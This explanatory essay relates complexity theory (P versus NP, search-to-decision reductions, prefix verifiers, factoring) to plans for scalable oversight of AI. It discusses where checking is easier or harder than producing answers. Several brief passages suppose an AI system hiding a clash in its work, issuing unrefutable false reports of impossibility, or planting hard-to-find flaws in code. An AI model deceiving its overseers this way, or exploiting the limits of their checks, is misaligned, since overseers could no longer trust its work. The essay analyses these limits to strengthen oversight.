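# When being able to check an answer implies being able to produce it: the generator-verifier gap in AI oversight

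## Checking, deciding and finding an answer, and why AI oversight depends on the difference

The generator-verifier gap is the difference in effort or reliability between checking answers to a task and producing them. A generator is a person, program or model that produces a candidate answer, and a verifier is one that judges a given candidate. The gap matters for artificial intelligence because many plans for supervising systems that outperform people assume that people will still be able to tell good work from bad when they cannot do the work themselves. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, offers a way to test that assumption. For many problems, a programmer can turn a procedure that only answers yes-or-no questions into one that finds solutions, so being able to judge is close to being able to produce.

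People often use "verification" for three different abilities, which a school's exam timetable helps to distinguish. Suppose a school has to fit 40 exams into ten time slots. Each of its 600 pupils sits eight exams, and no pupil may have two in the same slot.

Checking means testing whether a finished timetable obeys that rule. A clerk compares the slots for every pair of exams each pupil takes, which makes 28 comparisons per pupil and 16,800 in all. This requires no talent for timetabling, and a laptop can do it in an instant.

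Deciding means saying whether any clash-free timetable exists, without having to show one. Being able to check a timetable does not enable the clerk to do this. When the clerk finds a clash in one timetable, that rules out the timetable but reveals almost nothing about the other 10^40. A computer that tested a billion timetables every second would need about 3 × 10^23 years to check them all.

Finding means producing a timetable that works. Anyone who can always find one when it exists can also decide whether one exists, by running the search and answering "no" if it finds nothing. It is less obvious that someone who can only decide could also find one, but this is true for timetables.

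### P, NP and the question between them

Complexity theorists rate a method by how fast its number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Doubling the input multiplies that limit by four for n² or eight for n³. If a method takes 2^n steps, adding just one item to the input doubles the number of steps.

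P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a witness, meaning a solution or other evidence that a verifier can check in polynomial time. For the question "does a clash-free timetable exist?", the witness is the timetable. The definition requires witnesses only for "yes" answers. If no clash-free timetable exists, nobody knows of a kind of short evidence that would always prove it.

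An oracle is an imagined device that answers any question of one fixed kind in a single step. Theorists use oracles to ask what else would become easy if questions of that kind were easy. A timetable oracle would take the lists of exams and pupils and answer "yes" or "no", without showing a timetable.

The P versus NP problem is whether P and NP are the same class. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*, dates it to 4 May 1971, when Steve Cook introduced it in a paper on theorem proving. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, Fortnow distinguishes the formal conjecture from a looser reading, in which P = NP would mean that people can efficiently compute whatever they can efficiently verify. The looser reading is the one relevant to oversight, because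 it concerns whether answers that are easy to check are also easy to find.

The hardest problems in NP are the NP-complete ones. A polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for every problem in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false, and every condition is an "or" of three variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables, called a satisfying assignment, meets all the conditions. Timetabling is also NP-complete. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives another NP-complete example, which is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

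Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. The question was still open in early December 2026, but two results from that autumn came near it.

In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. According to the hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. The new algorithm, described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), beats every such bound once n is large enough, but its running time still grows faster than any polynomial. In practice, it doesn't make solutions any easier to find. Szeider calculated from the paper's parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive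 search on every input that fits in any computer's memory.

Then, on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. This version concerns circuits that can only add and multiply, and its test case is a pair of functions of an n × n table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant adds up n! products of entries, half of them with a minus sign. The permanent adds up the same products without the minus signs. Circuits of polynomial size can compute the determinant. For the permanent, Anthropic's proof gives a minimum size of 2 raised to a constant times (log n)^(4/3), which grows faster than any polynomial. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this does not settle P versus NP, because circuits that only add and multiply could be much weaker than ordinary computation. A function that polynomial-size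 circuits of this kind cannot compute might still be easy for a computer.

Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the October result had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% and that the November one had raised it to 96%. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine", but Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that one "is not far".

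Even a proof settling P versus NP would leave an overseer to work out the size of the generator-verifier gap for each task, because P versus NP concerns how the work grows on the worst inputs, and an overseer faces particular tasks of a particular size. Fortnow points out in the post *Uneasy Lies the Head* that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P ≠ NP could hold while existing solvers handle all the cases anybody cares about. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he notes that if P = NP, one could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. AI models now find proofs of major theorems even though nobody has shown that P = NP.

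### Scalable oversight and Leike's principle

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models to behave as people want, relies on human checking. People compare a model's responses and say which they prefer, and those preferences become the training signal. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he thought the method would not scale, because it assumes that people can tell which response is better and they will lose that ability as tasks get harder. He had made the same point earlier that year in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), with a graph in which the difficulty of the tasks AI can do rises as AI progresses and the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not keep up.

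Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge, or do, unaided. Leike's standard example is a language model that writes an entire code base. A person reading the code will miss subtle bugs. But a second model can point to one line and give an input on which it does the wrong thing, and the person can confirm this far more easily than they could have found the bug.

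In complexity theory, the input that triggers the bug is called a witness, because it proves that the bug exists. When the second model reports nothing, the person has no such evidence that the code is free of bugs, and approval depends on how thorough the model was. Leike acknowledges in the talk that the person can evaluate the code base with the assistant's help if the assistant is perfect at finding bugs, and that it may not find them all.

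The general principle behind the example, in Leike's words, is that "evaluation is easier than generation". *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* argues for it with several kinds of examples. If P ≠ NP, the principle is provably true for a large class of formal problems, and the known algorithms for many of them, such as satisfiability and proof search, support it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers judge their staff with much less effort than the staff put into the work, and reviewers spend far less time on a paper than its authors did.

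These examples involve different abilities. Reading a football score checks a finished game, while saying who is ahead in the middle of a chess game means judging an unfinished one. Someone who could judge chess positions perfectly could also play perfectly, by trying each legal move and keeping the one that leads to the best position. Spectators can judge positions without being able to play well because their judgement is rough. In many of the everyday examples, the evaluator also sees how things turn out, such as whether the phone's battery lasts. Leike leaves open how much easier evaluation is than generation without feedback from the real world. He also names exceptions to the principle, including handwritten signatures and encryption, and grants that his examples do not establish that it holds for alignment research, though he thinks they strongly suggest that it does.

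Leike's plan relies on the principle in two places. One is recursive reward modelling, in which people train an AI assistant on evaluation tasks they can judge unaided, then use it to help them judge tasks they could not judge alone. This lets them train another assistant for harder tasks still. Leike infers that if evaluation is easier than generation, a person with an assistant has an advantage over an AI generator of similar ability, so the process can be repeated on harder tasks. He does not expect this to continue indefinitely. In the talk, he said an obvious difficulty is knowing when to trust the assistant, since a model may become better than its trainers at identifying which tasks they cannot check.

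Assisted evaluation only has to extend as far as alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Here too, Leike relies on evaluation being easier than production, because he wants AI systems to produce most of that research while people concentrate on evaluating it. The systems would not have to be fully trustworthy, because people would discard any result they could not rigorously evaluate. He suggested that one round of assistance would already let people use all alignment research that has no flaws they could confirm once someone pointed them out. If research is as hard to evaluate as to produce, this part of the plan would save very little work.

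### What the gap means for an overseer

If checking is much easier than producing, an overseer can supervise work that they cannot do. An AI system may build the school's timetable by methods that nobody there understands, and may even try to hide a clash, but the clerk will find any clash by making the 16,800 comparisons. The clerk checks only the rule they were given, though. If the school forgot to say that two exams need the same laboratory, the clerk will approve a timetable even if it puts both there at the same time.

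Where producing is easier than checking, supervision by inspection fails. This happens in the timetable problem when the system reports that no clash-free timetable exists. Writing that report takes no effort, but the clerk could refute it only by finding a timetable. A school that rewards the system for every report it cannot refute will reward false reports of impossibility as well as true ones. Leike accepts that recursive reward modelling will not work well on tasks of this kind. The overseer can reject any work that comes without evidence, which means losing some correct work, or people can do the task themselves. Leike suspects that code nobody dares to run may be such a case, since rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw that someone has hidden in it.

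The gap can also close because the verifier is too capable. A clerk who can look at any partly filled exam timetable and reliably tell whether it can be completed successfully can also build one, by placing one exam at a time and keeping only the placements that pass. With 40 exams and ten slots, this takes at most 400 judgements. That is more work than making a single judgement, so giving the job to a machine may still save some labour. But the clerk could have done the job, so this case doesn't support a plan for supervising work that people cannot do.

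The same reasoning can be used to test claims about oversight. If someone claims that people could reliably judge every step of a task as it unfolds, even though no person could carry the task out, they have to explain why people couldn't do it by searching for steps they judge to be good. A good explanation might be that the overseer can judge only finished work, that the overseer is reliable on ordinary answers but not on the unusual ones a search would turn up, or that the search would need more judgements than people could feasibly make.

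## How yes-or-no answers are assembled into a solution

A programmer who queries an oracle for satisfiability learns only whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, but can find one by querying the oracle about a series of formulas in which more and more of the variables already have values. Theorists call this a search-to-decision reduction, a method that finds a solution through a modest number of queries to a decision procedure, which determines only whether a solution exists. Such reductions exist for satisfiability and the other NP-complete problems, a fact that Bellare and Goldwasser, in *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search*, count among the best known in the theory of computation.

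### Satisfiability, one variable at a time

Hadzilacos (2025), in *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*, gives the procedure for a formula with variables x1 to xn. The first step is to ask whether the formula is satisfiable, and the procedure stops if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, the next step is to replace x1 with 0 (false) everywhere and ask whether the new formula is satisfiable. If it is, x1 can stay at 0. If it isn't, x1 must be 1 (true), because the original formula has a satisfying assignment but none with x1 = 0. With x1 fixed at that value, the same step is repeated for x2, then x3, until every variable has a value.

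Take the formula with the four conditions (x1 or x2), (not x1 or x3), (not x1 or not x3) and (not x2 or not x3). Four questions are enough to solve it:

| Question | Values tried | What is left to satisfy | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | all four conditions | yes | a solution exists |
| 2 | x1 = 0 | x2, and (not x2 or not x3) | yes | x1 = 0 |
| 3 | x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | the first condition, which is now false | no | x2 = 1 |
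| 4 | x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 0 | nothing | yes | x3 = 0 |

The solution is 0, 1, 0. A formula with n variables takes n + 1 questions, one about the whole formula and one for each variable. The Indian Institute of Science's *Lecture 4* allows for up to 2n questions because it tests both values of each variable, but if the answer for one value is no, the answer for the other must be yes. With 100 variables, the procedure needs 101 questions, whereas trying assignments one by one could take 2^100 tests, or about 10^30.

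The programmer never has to undo a choice, because the oracle accepts a value only if the rest of the formula can still be satisfied. Someone working without the oracle might begin with x1 = 1. That breaks none of the four conditions, but the second now requires x3 to be 1 and the third requires it to be 0. The mistake is quick to find with three variables, but with hundreds it may take a long search through the values of the other variables.

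### Why it works for every NP-complete problem

The procedure relies on a property of satisfiability that theorists call self-reducibility. In Hemaspaandra's *The Power of Self-Reducibility* (2019), a problem has this property if one can easily settle any instance of it by settling smaller instances of the same problem. A formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of two smaller formulas is: the one with x1 true or the one with x1 false. (Some authors, including Hadzilacos, use the word for the search-to-decision reduction itself.)

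Self-reducibility alone does not make a problem easy. Splitting a formula on its first variable gives two formulas, splitting those gives four, and after n variables there are 2^n. The oracle shows which of the two formulas to keep at each split, so the programmer follows a single path.

Exam timetables work in a similar way, but the timetable oracle accepts only lists of exams and pupils, so the clerk can't tell it that French is in slot 3. Instead, the clerk merges exams. If any pupil takes both French and physics, the two exams need different slots. If nobody does, the clerk asks about an imaginary school where the two are a single exam, taken by every pupil of either subject. If that school has a clash-free timetable, the clerk keeps the merger. The clerk goes through the exams in turn, trying to merge each one with an existing group that has no pupils in common with it, and starts a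 new group if no merger works. If the real school has a clash-free timetable, this produces at most ten groups, and the clerk gives each group its own slot. Each exam takes at most ten questions, so 40 exams again take at most 400.

For NP-complete problems that do not split so easily into smaller instances of themselves, the Indian Institute of Science's lecture describes a method that uses satisfiability. NP-completeness provides efficient translations between the problem and satisfiability in both directions. The first turns an instance of the problem into a formula, so that any satisfying assignment yields a witness for the original instance. The programmer then runs the variable-by-variable procedure on that formula. Whenever the procedure needs to know whether a partly filled formula is satisfiable, the second translation turns that formula into an instance of the original problem,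 which the oracle can answer. These instances may look nothing like ordinary ones. A timetable oracle, for example, would have to be right about unrealistic schools whose exam lists encode parts of a logical formula.

Assembling a solution from yes-or-no answers connects the formal P versus NP question to its looser reading. If P = NP, searching for solutions is never much harder than verifying them (Harvard University lecture notes, 2021). Hadzilacos points out that nobody knows whether every problem in NP has its own search-to-decision reduction.

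### Finding the best solution

Often people want the best solution, not just any solution. In the travelling salesman problem, the aim is to find the cheapest tour that visits every city, given a table of travel costs between them. A yes-or-no oracle determines whether some tour costs at most b. Asking about b = 0, then 1, then 2 could take far too long, because a number with only a few digits can be very large. Hadzilacos therefore uses binary search, which halves the range with each question. If the cheapest tour costs between 0 and 1,000,000, the first question is whether any tour costs at most 500,000, and 20 questions are enough to find the exact figure. Jenner and Torán, in *The Complexity of Obtaining Solutions for Problems in NP and NL*, describe the second stage, in which the programmer holds the cost at its best value and builds a solution piece by piece.

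The University of Toronto's *Search and Optimization Problems* (2015) does the same for the largest group of mutual friends in a network, using an oracle that determines whether a group of size k exists. Once the programmer knows the largest k, they remove one person at a time and ask the oracle whether a group of that size remains, putting the person back if it doesn't. The people left after everyone has been tested are the group.

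These methods use about one question for each bit of the solution, and Jenner and Torán explain why far fewer would probably not be enough. Suppose a method could find satisfying assignments with a number of questions proportional to log n. There would be only polynomially many possible sequences of answers, so a programmer could run the method on every sequence, without the oracle, and check the resulting assignments. Because assignments are easy to check, this would take only polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

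### Judging unfinished text

A language model writes text as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. For text, a prefix verifier takes the place of the satisfiability oracle. It checks whether an unfinished answer can still be completed into a correct one. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) call it a process verifier in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. In their definition, given a set A of correct strings, the verifier accepts a string s if and only if some continuation of s, possibly an empty one, gives a string in A.

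With a perfect prefix verifier, writing a correct answer takes no skill. The writer tries tokens at each position until the verifier accepts one, then moves to the next. Producing a string of length D from a vocabulary of size V takes at most V × D questions to the verifier, although there are V^D possible strings. For an answer of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is up to 50 million questions, while the number of possible strings has 2,501 digits. A language model that proposed likely tokens first would need far fewer questions. Satisfiability is the case where V is 2 and D is the number of variables.

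Botta and colleagues calculate how much a prefix verifier reduces the number of calls to the generator, each of which yields one token. In their simplest case, the generator picks each token, 0 or 1, by a fair coin toss, and the only correct string is D zeros. Someone who can check only finished strings has to generate all D tokens before learning anything. Each string has a 1 in 2^D chance of being right, so the expected number of calls is D × 2^D. Someone with a perfect prefix verifier can reject a wrong token at once and draw again, so each position takes two draws on average and the whole string takes 2D calls. For D = 20, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million. For the same reason, a four-digit combination lock that clicks at each correct digit takes at most 40 trials to open, while a silent one can take up to 10,000.

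Botta and colleagues prove that producing a correct string can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even when checking a finished string is quick. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose from a list of D weights so that the chosen ones add up to exactly a given target. Each digit in a string of D zeros and ones shows whether to take the corresponding weight, and anyone can check the string by addition. An efficient way of generating correct strings would solve the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard when the weights can have many digits.

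A prefix verifier for this task would have to solve knapsack problems. Suppose the weights are 4, 7, 9 and 12 and the target is 16. If someone has taken the 4 and the 7, the verifier has to determine whether the 9 and the 12 can supply the missing 5, which they can't. If someone has taken the 4 and left the 7, the missing amount is 12, which they can supply. Each of these is a smaller instance of the same problem, so unless P = NP, no efficient program can solve them for every list of weights.

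The same conclusion applies more widely. By the V × D bound, if unfinished answers were easy to judge, answers would also be easy to produce. So wherever answers are hard to produce, unfinished ones must be hard to judge, even if finished ones are easy to check.

The bound assumes that the verifier knows everything a correct answer requires. Another theorem of Botta and colleagues concerns strings that must contain an even number of ones and that the generator must be able to produce. The generator tosses a coin for every token except the last. It then chooses the last token to make the number of ones odd, unless the earlier tokens match one secret sequence, in which case it makes the number even. Finding the secret sequence takes a number of calls proportional to 2^D. A prefix verifier that knew only the even-number rule would not help, because a last token can always make the count even,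 so the verifier would accept every unfinished string.

A perfect prefix verifier ensures that the answer is correct, but the answer may not be typical. Suppose a string of three coin tosses has to contain at least one 0. The verifier accepts 1 and then 11, but it rejects 111, so the last toss has to be 0. The string 110 therefore comes up a quarter of the time, and each of the other six correct strings comes up an eighth of the time. Botta and colleagues note that one good answer is often enough when the goal is a proof or a working program.

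### What the questions cost

Each question in the reduction depends on the earlier answers, so the questions come one after another. Suppose a formula requires exactly one of x1 and x2 to be 1. If the variables are checked separately, the oracle will confirm that x1 can be 0 and that x2 can be 0, but they cannot both be 0. Karp, Upfal and Wigderson (1985), in *Are Search and Decision Problems Computationally Equivalent?*, call this an "inherently sequential process". Their answer to the title question is yes for computers that work step by step in polynomial time, but less clear for fast parallel computation.

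The delay matters if people do the judging. If each judgement takes an hour, an answer with 500 positions takes at least 500 hours when reviewers settle one position at a time. Extra reviewers can share the options at one position, but they cannot start on the next until that one is settled. They could look ahead by judging every combination of the next few choices. For 20 choices between two options, blocks of five would take four rounds of 32 judgements, but larger blocks soon have too many combinations to judge.

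Cleverer questions can shorten the sequence for some problems. *An Õ(n^{3/7}) Round Parallel Algorithm for Matroid Bases* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) studies a family of problems that includes choosing cables to link towns without forming a loop. The oracle reports whether a set of cables is free of loops, and the aim is a loop-free set to which no cable can be added without forming a loop. Checking n cables one by one takes n rounds. The paper describes an older method, by Karp and his co-authors, that takes a number of rounds proportional to √n. It divides the cables into √n groups of √n cables each. In a single round, it asks about the first cable in each group, the first two, and so on up to the whole group. If a whole group is free of loops, the method keeps all of it. Otherwise, every group contains a cable that closes a loop with earlier ones in that group, and the method discards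 one such cable from each. Either way, one round settles about √n cables. The 2026 algorithm needs only about n^(3/7) rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, but no method can get below about n^(1/3) in general, even with polynomially many questions in each round.

For satisfiability, the programmer can use random choices to ask all the questions at once instead of in sequence, though this takes more questions. If a formula has exactly one satisfying assignment, as the four-condition example does, the programmer can ask about every variable simultaneously: is there a solution with x1 = 1, is there one with x2 = 1, and so on. For other formulas, Naik, Regan and Sivakumar's *On Quasilinear Time Complexity Theory* describes a technique by Valiant and Vazirani that adds random conditions to rule out some of the solutions. If a formula with n variables is satisfiable, there is at least a one in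 four chance that one of n + 1 versions with added conditions has exactly one solution. Asking about all n variables in each version takes n(n + 1) questions in a single round, or 420 for 20 variables. The programmer then checks the resulting assignments and tries again with new random conditions if none of them works. A reviewer who can judge only unfinished drafts could not answer these questions, because the random conditions do not correspond to the beginning of any draft.

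Asking one question for every variable takes time that can grow with the square of the formula's length, because each question contains a whole formula. Naik and colleagues proved that if a better reduction could run in quasi-linear time, meaning the input length n multiplied by a fixed power of log n, then every problem in NP could be solved in quasi-polynomial time, which is 2 raised to a fixed power of log n. They consider this unlikely. Their proof again removes the oracle. A quasi-linear reduction has time to write only a few questions that are more than half as long as the input, so a program can try both answers to each of them. The program answers the shorter questions by running itself on them, and checks the solution at the end.

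### Can the verifier judge unfinished answers?

Many people and programs can find mistakes in unfinished work without being prefix verifiers. A clerk who compares the slots in a half-filled timetable will find any existing clash, but a timetable with no clashes so far may still be impossible to complete. The choice x1 = 1 in the satisfiability example would pass the same kind of check. Someone who builds an answer using only this check may run into a huge number of dead ends.

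A plan in which people approve each step of an AI system's work therefore has to define approval. Approval could mean that the work contains no mistakes so far, which people may be able to judge reliably even for a task they could not do. It could instead mean that the work can still end in a correct answer, but people who could judge that reliably could also do the task, given time for up to V × D judgements. The first question for any oversight task is whether the verifier can tell if an unfinished answer can still become a correct one.

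## When being able to decide does not give the ability to find

The variable-by-variable procedure for satisfiability depends on self-reducibility and on the oracle also being correct on the smaller formulas. *Efficiently Listing Projected Trees, and Equivalence of Listing and Enumeration* (2026) gives the running time of such a search for any problem whose instances split in this way. If deciding takes f steps, splitting takes s steps and the solution has d bits, then finding a solution takes about (f + s) × d steps, provided the smaller instances are no slower to handle than the original. If a problem's instances don't split this way, or the decider is unreliable on the smaller ones, being able to decide may not help much in finding a solution.

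### Problems that do not split

Nobody can show that an NP problem lacks a search-to-decision reduction without also showing that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, every search in NP is easy. Bellare and Goldwasser therefore start from an unproved assumption about much longer computations. A method runs in double-exponential time if it takes at most 2^(c × 2^n) steps on an n-bit input, for some constant c. With c = 1, the limit is about four billion steps for a five-bit input and a 309-digit number of steps for a ten-bit input. EE is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves within such a limit. NEE is the class in which every "yes" has a witness that a verifier can check within such a limit. They prove that if EE ≠ NEE, then NP contains a problem for which search does not reduce to decision.

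One yes-or-no problem can have several kinds of witness, and some may be easier to find than others. Bellare and Goldwasser count search as reducing to decision if the reduction works for at least one kind. Their theorem therefore rules out a reduction for any kind of witness to the problem they construct. That problem cannot be NP-complete, because search reduces to decision for every NP-complete problem.

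The construction begins with a problem that is in NEE but not in EE. Each input of k bits gets extra zeros at the end until it is 2^(2^k) bits long. The zeros do not affect the answer, but theorists measure running time against the length of the input, so a double-exponential number of steps for the short input is only a polynomial number for the padded one. The padded problem is therefore in NP. It is not in P, because a polynomial-time method for the padded inputs would solve the original problem in double-exponential time.

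Padding also leaves very few inputs whose answer could be "yes". Of all strings of up to 65,536 bits, only 30 are padded versions of an original input, and a program can quickly reject the others.

Now suppose that a program could find witnesses by querying an oracle for this problem. The oracle's answers contain so little information that a programmer could run the program without it, by trying the possible answers. If the program asks about a string without the right padding, the answer is "no". For any other question, the programmer tries both answers, which splits the run in two. If the input has 65,536 bits and the program asks only about strings of that length or shorter, there are at most 2^30 runs, about a billion, which is less than the square of the input's length. Longer questions add more runs, but the number stays polynomial. In one of the runs every answer is correct, so that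 run produces a witness if there is one, and the programmer can recognise it by checking. This would solve the padded problem in polynomial time, which is impossible, so no such program exists.

It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary problems. Bellare and Goldwasser call their assumption natural, but Hemaspaandra (2017), in *Computational Social Choice and Computational Complexity*, calls it "extremely strong" and the constructed problem artificial. He adds that search clearly reduces to decision for almost all natural problems.

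Bellare and Goldwasser suggest one natural problem that may be an exception. The problem is to decide whether a number x is a square modulo N, meaning that some whole number's square leaves the same remainder as x when divided by N. For example, 15 is a square modulo 77, because 13² is 169, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 77. Either the root 13 or the factorisation 77 = 7 × 11 would serve as a witness. An oracle could confirm that 15 is a square and decide the same question for many other numbers, but Bellare and Goldwasser knew of no general way to use its answers to find a root or a factorisation.

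### Questions whose answer is always yes

A decider doesn't help find a solution when every instance has one, because it always answers yes. *The Relative Complexity of NP Search Problems* (Beame, Cook and colleagues, 1995) studies such problems, which are called total search problems. In one of them, the input is a list of numbers and a prime, and the task is to find two different subsets of the list whose products leave the same remainder when divided by the prime. A list of twenty numbers has 1,048,576 subsets. If the prime is below a million, there are fewer remainders than subsets, so two subsets must share a remainder. This argument doesn't identify the two subsets, and finding them is at least as hard as computing discrete logarithms, a problem whose difficulty some encryption relies on.

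Another example is a road network in which exactly three roads meet at every town. If there is one round trip that visits every town once, there is always a second. The proof represents the trips as points in an enormous graph and shows that the number of these points is even, so there cannot be just one.

Beame and colleagues also study a simpler version of this argument. A graph with exponentially many points consists of separate paths and loops, and the searcher knows one end of one path. That path must have another end, but a program that can only look up a point's neighbours may have to follow the path for an exponential number of steps to reach it. This is because an adversary who invents the graph while answering the look-ups can keep making the path longer.

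Factoring is the best-known case in which a fast test shows that a solution exists without finding it. A composite number has factors other than 1 and itself. If an odd number p is prime, dividing 2^(p − 1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is composite, but the remainder does not reveal the factors, 7 and 13. A computer can do this calculation quickly for numbers with hundreds of digits. Some composite numbers pass this test, but since 2002 mathematicians have had a polynomial-time test that is always right.

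The remainder 64 is a witness that 91 is composite, because anyone can repeat the calculation. Compositeness therefore has one kind of witness that is easy to find and another, a factor, that seems hard to find. Whether being able to decide gives the ability to find depends on which kind of witness the searcher wants.

The variable-by-variable procedure does not help here. A programmer can write a formula whose satisfying assignments are the pairs of factors of 91, and the compositeness test guarantees that the formula is satisfiable. But once the programmer fixes the first bit of one factor, the question is whether 91 has a factor with that first bit, which the test does not decide. Hemaspaandra describes a general result of this kind, which Borodin and Demers proved in 1976. It assumes that some problem outside P has quickly checkable evidence for both its "yes" and its "no" answers, which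 is true if factoring is hard. Under that assumption, there is a family of satisfiable formulas that a program can recognise quickly, but no polynomial-time program can find satisfying assignments for all of them. Fixing a variable can produce a formula outside the family, where the fast test does not apply.

Answers to a more detailed question would be enough to factor a number. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) uses the question of whether x has a factor no larger than b, which allows a binary search. For 91, learning that there is no factor up to 5, that there is one up to 7, and that there is none up to 6 identifies 7 as a factor. A 2,048-bit number would take at most 1,024 questions. Anyone who could answer this question quickly could also factor quickly, so this question is no longer easy to decide.

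For other total problems, the more detailed question may be harder than the search. Knowing whether any second round trip uses a particular road would guide the search, but someone who will accept any second trip does not need to know this. Beame and colleagues proved that when programs can learn about their input only through an oracle, some total search problems are not equivalent in difficulty to any yes-or-no problem.

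Being able to factor smaller numbers probably does not help with factoring a larger one either. Harsha, Mitropolsky and Rosen (2022) proved in *Downward Self-Reducibility in TFNP* that if it did, factoring would belong to one of the smallest known classes of total search problems. They take this as evidence that factoring, unlike satisfiability, does not reduce to smaller instances of itself.

All of this depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved, though nobody has published a polynomial-time method for non-quantum computers either. In October 2026, Rousseau proved in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^{o(1)}* that a method without random choices can factor N in a number of steps that grows more slowly than any fixed power of N. The previous record for such methods was about N^(1/5). Because N doubles with each extra bit, the new bound is still not polynomial in the number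 of bits. Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher had factored an 896-bit number a month before Rousseau's result, using the company's AI model Claude and idle graphics processors. Ivezic judged that 2,048-bit numbers, a common size in RSA encryption, were still out of reach.

There may also be faster methods that nobody has published. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes and are withholding their methods. Three days earlier, the NSA (the US signals-intelligence agency) and two other government offices had said that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the agency's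 advice that the weakened schemes are probably 256-bit elliptic curves, which do not depend on factoring. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) wrote that RSA, which does depend on factoring, "might" be fine as a stopgap. Factoring therefore illustrates a gap between the published methods for deciding and finding, but the true gap could be smaller.

The same kind of gap can arise in voting. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton (2012), in *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems*, consider a voter who knows all the other ballots and wants a favourite candidate to win. As a simple illustration, suppose the candidates' names encode a number, and the favourite wins if this voter's ballot encodes a factor of that number other than 1 and the number itself. Counting the votes takes one division, and a compositeness test shows whether a winning ballot exists, but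 the voter would have to factor the number to find one. Under the same assumption as Borodin and Demers's result, Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that some election systems have this gap for strategic voting, for bribery and for some ways of dividing up the voters or candidates.

These election systems are contrived. For attacks that add or delete voters or candidates, the same paper proves that search reduces to decision under every election system. Suppose a campaigner can remove up to K voters. The campaigner removes one, asks the oracle whether the candidate could win with at most K − 1 further removals, and puts the voter back if the answer is no. Each removal leaves a smaller election, which the oracle can also decide. Someone looking for a winning ballot cannot proceed this way, because a half-completed ballot does not give the oracle an election to decide.

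### Deciders that are right about most inputs

Unlike oracles, real deciders make mistakes. Average-case complexity studies methods that work on most inputs drawn from some distribution, such as randomly generated formulas. A decider can be extremely accurate by this standard and still be useless for search, because the questions in a search are not a random sample from that distribution.

Suppose a program reliably decides whether random formulas can be satisfied when every condition has three variables. Once a programmer fixes the value of one variable, some conditions have only two left, and as more are fixed, some have only one. The program's record on the original formulas does not show how well it would do on these.

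*Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) shows how a search can fail even when the decider it relies on is rarely wrong. If each possible witness is treated as a binary number, binary search can find the smallest witness by repeatedly asking whether there is a witness no larger than w. Suppose witnesses have 100 bits and the decider is wrong only when w has the same first 20 bits as the smallest witness. For a random w, the decider is then wrong about one time in a million. The search finds the first 20 bits correctly, but its other 80 questions all use values of w for which the decider is wrong, so 2^80 possible witnesses remain.

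Ben-David, Chor and colleagues (1989) found a way to search for a witness using questions that do not depend on earlier answers. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain it first for instances that have only one witness. For each position i, the programmer asks the decider whether there is a witness whose i-th bit is 1. Every question consists of the original instance and a position number, so if the instance is typical, the questions are too. If witnesses are 100 bits long and the decider is wrong about one such question in 10,000, at most one instance in 100 gets any wrong answers.

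If there are several witnesses, the answers can combine parts of different witnesses, so the programmer has to isolate a single one with Valiant and Vazirani's random conditions. A randomly chosen hash function assigns a string of bits to every possible witness, and the questions are restricted to witnesses whose string starts with j zeros. If there are 1,000 witnesses and j is 10, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being included, so there is a good chance that exactly one is.

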